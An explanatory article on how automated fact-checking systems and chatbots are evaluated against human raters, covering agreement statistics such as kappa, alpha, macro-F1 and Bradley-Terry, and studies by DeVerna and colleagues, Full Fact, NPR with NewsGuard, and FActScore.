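# Evaluating automated fact-checking against human raters

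## What is rated in an automated fact-check, and the statistics used

Fact-checking is assessing whether a claim made in speech or writing is true. Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States do it by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021). An automated fact-check is an AI system's verdict on a claim, often with evidence and an explanation. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed dividing the job into steps that software could do one at a time, and researchers still follow their division, according to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026).

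Researchers evaluate automated fact-checking systems in three ways. They compare a system's verdicts with human verdicts, rate its fact-checks or rank them against others, and classify the errors in its text. What the results mean depends largely on the method and on who does the judging.

### The steps of a fact-check

Someone might cite the old saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice in an online post, as a reason to shelter under a tree it has already hit.

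The system first has to choose this claim from everything that people post. Some systems look for claims worth checking, usually meaning those whose truth the public would want to know. Others look for claims that somebody could check with readily available evidence. Guo and colleagues say that "I woke up at 7 am today" fails the second test because nobody can collect the evidence, and that "cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is a matter of taste. The lightning claim passes both tests. A rater at this step judges whether the system picked a claim that people can check and ought to check. Opinions on what ought to be checked differ between social groups and change with the news.

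Next the system retrieves evidence from an encyclopaedia, a database or the open web. Suppose it returns two passages. In one, a weather service reports that lightning strikes the Empire State Building about twenty times a year. The other explains how thunderclouds build up charge. A rater can mark the first as relevant and the second as irrelevant, and can also judge whether the source is trustworthy and whether one building is enough evidence. Most systems assume the source is reliable and treat truth as consistency with it, which is why Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

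The verdict comes next, here "refuted". Some researchers use two labels, many add a third for "not enough information", and one large collection of claims from fact-checking websites has between 2 and 27 labels depending on the site. To judge a verdict, researchers have a rater label the same claim and then compare the two labels. This is easy to do at scale, and much of the field has done only this. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from such tools, cites a content analysis in which 81% of papers aiming to automate fact-checking relied solely on classification.

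Last, the system writes an explanation, which says that lightning can hit one place many times and that it hits the Empire State Building about twenty times a year. Guo and colleagues list three qualities to look for. A readable explanation is clear, a plausible one is convincing, and a faithful one reflects how the system really reached its verdict. Raters can hardly judge faithfulness from the text, because a model may have learned the answer in training and then used the weather page to justify it. They can check whether the evidence supports each statement. If the system had written "two hundred times a year", the verdict would still be right, but the explanation would contain an unsupported statement.

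Some systems now write whole articles. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) presents one such system and describes how the field moved from verdicts to short justifications and then to full articles. For *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), Sahnan and colleagues interviewed four experts from leading fact-checking organisations about what such an article must contain. The experts wanted the origin of the claim, the context in which it was spreading, an argument from the evidence to the verdict, and sources that readers could consult. One added that some organisations also require a reason why the claim was worth checking. An article on the lightning claim would therefore have to discuss the tree. It would also contain many more statements that could be wrong than a short explanation would.

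### The raters and the three instruments

Professional fact-checkers know the standards of the trade, but they are few and busy. Subject experts, such as a doctor judging a medical claim, can settle questions that a generalist can't. Paid annotators label claims in large numbers under written guidelines. James (2026) reports in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, that their combined labels can be highly reliable for general tasks, although a flat rate per item encourages them to rush. Lay readers are the intended audience of most fact-checks, and researchers can ask them different things. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), for example, participants judged whether they could rely on an AI system's verdict, how confident they were, and how much its explanation helped. Platform users rate what they come across without being recruited by a researcher, so they choose what to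 rate. Some researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that does the rating, instead of people. James finds that such judges are often more consistent than people but can reproduce systematic biases.

The methods these raters use suit different questions. Agreement with a human label shows whether a system reaches the same verdict as a person. Preferences, rankings and rating scales show which fact-check people would rather have, or how good they think it is. In error coding, raters check a text against a fixed list of faults, such as an unsupported statement or irrelevant context, and count the ones they find.

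The same text can do well on one rating and badly on another. The lightning explanation with "two hundred times a year" matches the human verdict, and it might also win a preference test because the number is striking. Only a rater who compares it with the weather page will mark it down.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a system, give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because the agreement expected by chance varies. Raters who guess at random agree on half the claims when there are two labels and on a third when there are three. Chance agreement also rises when one label dominates. In their survey of the mathematics of these measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category.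 Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² of the items, or 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. One label often dominates in fact-checking data too, presumably because professionals pick doubtful claims. The test set that Sahnan and colleagues used has 380 claims labeled "false" and 67 labeled "true".

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

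κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Aₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of claims the first rater gave that label times the share the second rater gave it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 claims as true or false. They agree that 70 are false and that 10 are true, and the other 20 split evenly:

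| | Rater B: false | Rater B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: false | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: true | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 80%. Each rater labeled 80 claims "false" and 20 "true", so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The raters achieved 12 of the 32 percentage points of agreement possible above chance.

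Kappa seems low for two raters who agreed on 80% of the claims because one label, "true", was rare. Rater A called 20 claims true, and rater B confirmed only 10 of those. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa comes close to the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. If the 80 agreements had been split evenly, 40 on true and 40 on false, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6.

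A sample of 100 claims also leaves kappa uncertain. Cohen's approximate formula gives a standard error of 0.125 here, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62. James recommends reporting such an interval, as do Artstein and Poesio. Testing whether kappa is above zero is of little use, because better-than-chance agreement is not enough to make raters acceptable.

Conventions differ on how high kappa should be. On a scale common in medicine, 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, suggested 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and reported a kappa of 0.619 between annotators on the verdicts. They call that substantial,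 but it is below Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. A system that disagrees with some of these reference labels may therefore agree with another competent annotator.

### More than two raters, and degrees of disagreement

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per claim. For one claim, count the pairs of raters who agree:

agreement on one claim = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

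where n is the number of raters, nₖ is the number who chose label k, and the sum runs over the labels. If two of three raters choose "refuted" and one chooses "supported", the sum is 2 and the result 2/6, or a third: of the three possible pairs, one agrees. The average over all claims is Aₒ. For Aₑ, pool the labels from all the raters, square each label's share of the pool and add the squares. Then apply the same formula as for Cohen's kappa. Despite its name the measure generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which also pools the raters, whereas Cohen gave each rater a separate distribution. In practice the two usually lie close together.

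Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same claim, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole pool. With plain categories, the distance is 0 for the same label and 1 for different ones. In the example above, Dₒ is 0.20, Dₑ is 0.322 and alpha is 0.378, slightly above kappa because of a small correction for sample size. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and no missing data, but in Artstein and Poesio's derivation alpha is nearly the same as Scott's pi. Kappa, pi and alpha are almost equal in the example because the two raters used each label as often as each other.

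Alpha can handle missing labels, which is useful when no rater has seen every claim. It also lets researchers count some disagreements as smaller than others. If one rater says "true", plain kappa treats "mostly true" and "false" from another rater as equal disagreements, whereas alpha can assign "mostly true" a smaller distance. Cohen's weighted kappa does the same for two raters. On a five-point scale, a gap of four points counts four times as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights. The choice of weights therefore changes the coefficient calculated from the same ratings.

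This matters most for rating scales, on which raters score clarity or helpfulness from, say, one to five. Correlation can mislead here because it doesn't measure whether raters give the same scores. If one rater gives three explanations 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though they never agree. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, because scores tend to bunch. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of machine-extracted legal reasoning, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the scores were in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was already high, and the mismatches were enough to push kappa below zero. On another measure in the same study, where the values were well spread, weighted kappa reached 0.85 to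 0.91.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure because raters who put everything in one category have not shown that they can tell the categories apart. That is fair, but their labels may still be mostly correct, so it makes sense to report both raw and chance-corrected agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappa and percent agreement to separate inconsistent judging from the effect of lopsided labels.

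### Scoring verdicts against a reference label

When one side of the comparison is a system and the other a human reference label, many researchers report accuracy, which is percent agreement under another name, together with macro-F1. For each label they compute precision (of the claims to which the system gave this label, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the claims that deserved the label, the share that got it). F1 combines the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels:

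F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = (F1 for label 1 + … + F1 for label m) / m

If rater A in the table is the reference and rater B is the system, precision and recall for "false" are both 70/80, so F1 is 0.875. For "true" both are 10/20, so F1 is 0.5. Macro-F1 is 0.69. A program that answers "false" every time also has 80% accuracy, but its F1 for "true" is 0, its macro-F1 is only 0.44, and its kappa is 0. Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, so a system that has only learned which answer is most common gets a low score.

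Macro-F1 has weaknesses too. For any one label, ten wrong uses lower the score as much as ten omissions, as the formula in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows, although a newsroom might mind one far more than the other. The name also covers two formulas. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) points out that some researchers average precision and recall over the labels and then combine them, rather than combining them for each label first. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank competing systems differently, so readers need to know which formula was used.

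### Preferences and rankings

No reference label exists for which of two explanations is better. Researchers show raters both and record the choice. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a strength for each competitor. If a and b are the strengths of A and B, both positive numbers, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − v))

where u and v are the natural logarithms of a and b. Most studies report strengths on this logarithmic scale, and only the differences between them carry meaning, so analysts fix one competitor at zero or make the strengths sum to zero. A difference of 0 is an even contest. A difference of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

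Small differences in strength are easy to overrate. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field study on X, Li and Bakker (2026) found a difference of 0.178 in favor of AI-written notes over human-written ones, after excluding the 71.0% of comparisons that were ties. This corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.178), or 54.4%, for the AI-written notes. When analysts drop ties, the win rate describes only the cases in which a rater had a preference, though extensions of the model can include ties.

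With two competitors, the model adds little to a simple percentage. It is more useful with three or more, because the differences between competitors can be added. If A leads B by 0.178 and B leads C by 0.5, A should beat C about 66% of the time, even if no rater compared A with C. The comparisons must link every competitor to the rest, directly or through others.

Raters may also rank several fact-checks at once. An extension called the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best fact-check, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each pick is proportional to the fact-check's strength. For three fact-checks with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the probability that a rater ranks them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or 1/3.

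The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the articles' strengths lie on a single scale. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure of this assumption to rock-paper-scissors. Raters might prefer article A to B for its brevity, B to C for its sources and C to A for its tone. The model will still return strengths, but no set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences. A high strength also does not imply accuracy, since the best of three poor articles will still rank first.

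### Shared errors

Suppose two raters both grew up with the saying about lightning, and both label it "supported" without opening the weather page. They agree completely, but both are wrong. If they rated 100 claims this way and used both labels, kappa could be 1. Artstein and Poesio compare such raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice. Agreement coefficients measure reliability, meaning whether different people apply the labels in the same way, but they can't show validity, meaning whether the labels are correct.

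Raters can make the same mistakes. Those with the same training tend to agree, and James warns that uniform groups of experts may amplify a common bias. Tight deadlines can push everyone to the same superficial reading. A system can also share its raters' mistakes. If the raters took their labels from Wikipedia and the system searches it too, an error there will be counted as a correct answer.

Agreement can be low even when raters are careful. If a politician takes credit for gains in both employment and productivity but is right about only one, some raters can choose "false" and others "half true". Guo and colleagues suggest dividing such a claim before anyone labels it.

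To guard against shared error, researchers usually have at least three raters work independently from written instructions that stay the same throughout. Discussion before labeling spoils the measurement because it produces agreement that others could not reproduce. Researchers can also measure each rater's accuracy directly by mixing in hidden test claims whose answers they already know.

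## Chatbots against professional fact-checkers' verdicts

Professional fact-checkers have published verdicts on tens of thousands of claims, and researchers can use these as reference labels without paying for new ones. They ask a language model for its verdict on each claim and count how often it matches the fact-checkers' verdict. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, ran such a test on claims that PolitiFact checked between its launch in 2007 and October 2024.

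They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims sampled from every year of the archive. Each model saw the claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or "pants on fire". The researchers added a seventh option, "not enough information", so a model could decline to rule. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores don't describe today's chatbots.

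### What the models scored

The table gives results for 14 of the models. In the "claim only" columns, the models had no summaries, though the two Search models could look things up on the web. Accuracy counts a refusal to give a verdict as an incorrect answer.

| Model | Accuracy, claim only | Macro-F1, claim only | Accuracy, with six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Always answering "false"* | 31% | 0.08 | – |
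| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 0.14 | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 20% | 0.15 | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24% | 0.20 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25% | 0.25 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 0.32 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 0.25 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 0.29 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 0.25 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 0.31 | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 0.23 | 86% |
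| GPT-4o | 27% | 0.26 | 86% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 0.38 | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 61% | 0.57 | 84% |
| GPT-4o Search | 77% | 0.76 | 92% |

The first row is a baseline that answers "false" to every claim. It would be right 31% of the time, because PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims "false". Of the models in the table that worked without web search, only o1 clearly beat this accuracy. The models compare better on macro-F1, where the baseline scores only 0.08.

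The task was difficult partly because the models were not given the date of each claim, which PolitiFact shows readers beside the claim. A claim that unemployment is at a ten-year low can be true in one year and false in another.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did little better. Three of the four improved on the standard model from the same company, by an average of 0.06 in macro-F1. Of these, o1 gained the most and o3-mini almost nothing. The fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 0.03 lower. Reasoning longer doesn't help much when the model lacks a fact, such as what a senator's bill contained in 2011.

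Web search greatly improved the results of OpenAI's models, with GPT-4o rising from 27% to 77%. But 46% of the answers from GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim, so in those cases the model could have read the reference label before giving its verdict. Google's models gained nothing from search and almost never cited a page.

In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating, and removed every PolitiFact page from the search results. DeVerna and colleagues describe Quelle and Bovet's results on the six-point scale as low and inconsistent, with accuracy on individual ratings ranging from 0% to 86%. Removing the pages makes the test harder and more like the job of a fact-checker, who has no finished article to consult when a claim is new. The models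 may still have had access to PolitiFact's conclusions, since other outlets may have repeated them and the articles may have been in the training data.

### What the curated evidence contained

DeVerna and colleagues also built a database of 24,451 GPT-3.5 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, software found the three, six or nine most similar summaries and gave them to the model. Macro-F1 rose by 233% on average, and the researchers concluded that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough once they have it.

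However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating in brackets, and the summary of the right article was among those supplied for about 97% of claims. A model therefore had to recognise which summary matched the claim and copy the rating. The last column of the table measures this skill, which is useful for matching new posts to old fact-checks but is little guide to how a model would weigh evidence on an unchecked claim. The smallest Llama model scored only 41% even on this task.

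One author and a trained student also each checked 100 summaries by hand against the original articles. One rater marked all 100 as faithful, and the other marked 97 as faithful and three as having minor inaccuracies. They agreed on 97% of the summaries, but kappa is zero, another case of the kappa paradox.

### How often the models declined to rule

With summaries, the models gave one of PolitiFact's ratings for about 90% of claims and answered "not enough information" for most of the rest. DeVerna and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only when the search had failed to find the matching article. The search failed on about 3% of claims, so most refusals were wrong by this standard, and the models still rated many of the claims whose article was missing.

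This explains why accuracy with summaries stops at around 85% for so many models. When GPT-4o gave a rating, it was right about 97% of the time, averaged over the six ratings. Most of its misses were refusals. A newsroom might well prefer a refusal to a wrong rating, but accuracy counts both as errors.

Refusals were nearly twice as common for "pants on fire" claims, for which the search also failed more often. The researchers give refusal rates only for the runs with summaries, so it isn't clear how much of the low scores on the claim alone came from refusals rather than wrong verdicts.

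Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most chatbots declined most questions on news and politics in 2024. A year later, they answered every prompt in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Over the same year, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%. Some of that rise may come from questions that the chatbots would previously have declined.

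### Near misses on a six-point scale

PolitiFact's ratings have an order, which accuracy and F1 ignore. Suppose a system rates 60 claims, ten for each PolitiFact rating, with the following results (invented for illustration):

| PolitiFact's rating | System: true | mostly true | half true | mostly false | false | pants on fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | **5** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly true | 2 | **4** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
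| Half true | 0 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly false | 0 | 0 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **6** | 2 |
| Pants on fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | **4** |

The system matches PolitiFact exactly on 27 claims, or 45%. It lands on the right rating or the one next to it for 58, or 97%. The other measures fall between these or below them:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 45% |
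| Match within one step | 97% |
| Match after merging into two labels (top three ratings, bottom three) | 88% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.34 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.69 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.88 |

Unweighted kappa is (0.45 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167), or 0.34, which is "fair" on the medical scale. For linear weighted kappa, the distances between the two ratings add up to 35 steps over 60 claims, an average of 0.58. The average expected by chance, given how often each side used each rating, is 1.86 steps, so kappa is 1 − 0.58/1.86, or 0.69. With quadratic weights it is 0.88, because nearly all the errors are a single step. For the same 60 answers, Krippendorff would accept the quadratic figure as reliable and reject the unweighted one.

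Counting a rating as correct when it is within one step of the fact-checker's can also overstate agreement. In the PolitiFact sample, 3,681 claims are rated "mostly false", "false" or "pants on fire". A program that always answered "false" would be within one step on all of them and score 60%, but its kappa would be zero, weighted or unweighted.

Merging labels has a similar effect and explains some of the disagreement between published results. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only choices were true and false. On the six-point scale, it correctly labeled only 10% of the "true" claims and 47% of the "mostly true" ones.

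DeVerna and colleagues scored only exact matches, so their figures don't show how far off the weak models' wrong ratings usually were. Their best system, GPT-4o Search with summaries, correctly identified at least 93% of the claims in every category except "pants on fire", where it identified 64%. It was also wrong more often when it answered "false" than when it gave any other rating, which suggests that it rated most of the missed "pants on fire" claims "false", one step away. The prompt defines both ratings as inaccurate, but a "pants on fire" claim must also be ridiculous, which evidence can't settle and fact-checkers could easily disagree about.

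### How far professionals agree with each other

Chloe Lim compared ratings by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018). The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less in the ambiguous middle of the scale, on statements that one of them might call "half true" or "mostly false".

Sian Lee and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023). They compared the ratings of 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, a website best known for checking rumours, had checked. After adjusting for minor differences between the ratings, they found one conflict.

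The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues set aside minor differences that an exact-match score on six labels would count as errors. The studies also cover different kinds of claims. A politician's statement about the budget is often partly right, whereas a rumour checked by both PolitiFact and Snopes is usually false. Both studies include only claims that two organisations chose to check, and these may not be typical of other claims.

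This limits the score that even an excellent model could get. Suppose a large panel of fact-checkers settles the best rating for every claim, and PolitiFact gives that rating 80% of the time. A model that always agreed with the panel would match PolitiFact on only 80% of claims. If a second organisation were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, the two would match on about 65% of claims, because both would give the best rating on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and occasionally both would make the same mistake.

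A chatbot's best possible score against fact-checkers' verdicts is below 100% but higher than the rate at which two organisations agree. A chatbot could therefore exceed that agreement rate, which is sometimes treated as the ceiling, without being better than the professionals. Organisations also share some errors because they read the same reports and one another's articles, so the ceiling is hard to calculate from agreement alone.

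Nobody knows the true ceiling for PolitiFact, and 80% is only an example. But a model that scored well above the ceiling would have to be reproducing PolitiFact's habits or reading its verdicts. GPT-4o Search, which scored 92%, was reading the verdicts, since it had the summaries. For a model without the summaries, the difference between 75% and 85% could easily result from where PolitiFact draws the line between "half true" and "mostly false".

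A single fact-checking organisation can also have a slant. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the sources cited by OpenAI's search models leaned left, with or without PolitiFact's own pages, although NewsGuard gave nearly 99% of them a good credibility rating. If the reference labels leaned the same way, comparing the models with them would not reveal the slant. A test against several organisations would be more informative, but too few claims have ratings from more than one.

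### Asking the same question again

In the PolitiFact test, each model gave one answer per claim in each setting. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has asked its questions more than once, in two separate projects.

Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots the same question before and after it published a fact-check. It counted 39 major errors in five months, many involving pictures or videos. Grok and ChatGPT said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini identified an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real.

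Some chatbots repeated their errors after Full Fact had published its fact-checks. Both versions of Gemini still said the Artemis image was real, while Grok and ChatGPT no longer appear in the list of errors for that image. Grok again said that a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was genuine. Grok had also wrongly said that Zohran Mamdani claimed the UK had "lost its moral compass". Asked again later, it made a new error, saying that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

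This design avoids the main weakness of the PolitiFact test, because Full Fact's article did not yet exist in the first round. But the design can't show that the article caused a later correction. Other outlets may have covered the same picture in the meantime, the company may have updated its model, or the chatbot may give different answers on different days.

Full Fact's newer project measures that last possibility. For the benchmark it introduced in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. The first results came out in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* and cover 22 questions over ten weeks. They run from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact wrote its own benchmark answer to each, and its staff annotated the chatbots' responses by hand against five criteria:

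- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

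Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and that none repeated the central falsehood behind the sensitive ones. However, some chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Attribution to sources varied. In a few cases the same question produced clearly inconsistent answers over time, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

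Repeating a test can distinguish consistent errors from random ones. Two chatbots could both score 90% on any given day, one because it is always wrong about the same tenth of the questions and the other because it gets each question right nine days out of ten, at random. A one-day test can't tell them apart, but over a week the second has a 52% chance of getting any particular question wrong at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). A user could catch the second chatbot's mistakes by asking again the next day, but not the first's, because its wrong answers don't change.

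A change of answer isn't always a fault. If the government changes a benefit rate on a Monday, a chatbot that gives the same figure on Sunday and Tuesday is consistent but out of date. Raters have to decide whether the facts changed before they mark a chatbot down for changing its answer, which requires up-to-date benchmark answers.

Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers. That is plenty for measuring how consistently it answers those questions, but 22 questions are rather few for judging its accuracy in general.

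### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Chatbots did better in a test from the summer of 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?" The other assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

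NPR then compared each response with NewsGuard's own fact-check of the narrative and asked three things:

1. Did the opening give an accurate yes or no, or challenge the false premise?
2. Did the body accurately analyse the premise or the sourcing at any point?
3. Did the response reach the right conclusion?

Three yeses counted as a "debunk", three noes as a "fail", and any mixture as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

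The muddled category matters because companies dispute it. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count answers like this as debunks. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions. The first objection has some force, but less for readers who stop after the first paragraph.

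NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. It counted only complete failures, which for a page of search results meant that every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even against this lenient standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links.

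The three-quarters figure comes from 180 answers, but they cover only 15 narratives. If the chatbots tended to be right or wrong on the same narratives, the uncertainty would be closer to that of a sample of 15, which would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

NPR's result looks better than Full Fact's partly because NPR's raters checked the gist of an answer and its central facts, not every sentence. A chatbot that correctly denied a story but gave an old casualty figure would get full marks from NPR and lose some on Full Fact's timeliness criterion. The results are close on whether chatbots repeat the core misinformation, which both tests cover. The chatbots in Full Fact's benchmark did not repeat it either.

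The material was also easier than in Full Fact's earlier trial. The narratives had been circulating for up to seven months, so corrections had time to appear online, whereas Full Fact asked its first question before its own correction existed. Answering a typed question about a monastery is also a different task from deciding whether a picture is real. NPR and NewsGuard left out the hardest type of prompt in NewsGuard's regular audits, which imitates a malicious user trying to produce false content, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. The 2026 result therefore can't be compared with the 35% from 2025 to show progress.

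NPR and NewsGuard collected the chatbots' answers in mid-July and did not track changes over time. If a chatbot's answers about a narrative vary from day to day, it would be recorded as debunking the narrative or failing to, depending on the day. Ten weeks of daily answers would show the variation. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, also told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually gets a better response. If so, a first answer understates what a persistent user could get.

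## Agreement on single facts in long answers

Researchers split an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and check each fact separately. This lets them count small errors, such as a wrong date, that NPR's raters let pass. People then label the same facts, and researchers compare those labels with the automatic checker's results to judge how far to trust it.

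### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method on which most current checkers are based. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based chatbot Perplexity for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, because biographies mostly contain specific statements and little opinion. A language model broke each sentence into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the list. Freelance fact-checkers then marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant.

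One sentence in a biography of Ylona Garcia listed three television shows in which she had supposedly appeared, and it yielded eight facts. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in one of the shows. It did not support two others, her appearances in the other two shows. The fact-checkers marked the last two facts, that those two programmes are TV shows, as irrelevant because they matter only if she appeared in them.

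The score is a simple fraction:

factual precision = supported facts / all facts

A system's FActScore is an average over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. Min and colleagues say that irrelevant facts should be excluded when scoring a biography, but these percentages can be reproduced only by keeping irrelevant facts in the denominator. Excluding them would raise Perplexity's score to about 85%, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

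A second fact-checker labeled a tenth of the data, and the two agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the system.

This work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their software finds the five most relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page and uses a language model to label the fact true or false. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. But that comparison uses totals, in which mistakes can cancel out. If a checker accepts ten false facts and rejects ten true ones, its total is right even though 20 of its labels are wrong. One version put ChatGPT's score at 58.7%, almost the same as the human figure, but its F1 for finding unsupported facts was only 0.71.

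*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the commercial models inside the checker with open ones. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, but the ranking of the ten systems tested did not change. The method is therefore more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring the accuracy of any one of them.

### What later checkers changed

The automatic version of FActScore checks each fact against a single page and without the surrounding text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but this isn't on Flaherty's page, so FActScore marked it as unsupported. If the splitting step had produced "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the checker could not have identified the film.

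SAFE, a 2024 checker, deals with both problems. It rewrites each fact to stand alone, discards facts it rates as irrelevant, runs five Google searches by default and has a language model judge the results. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details such as dates and places attached to them.

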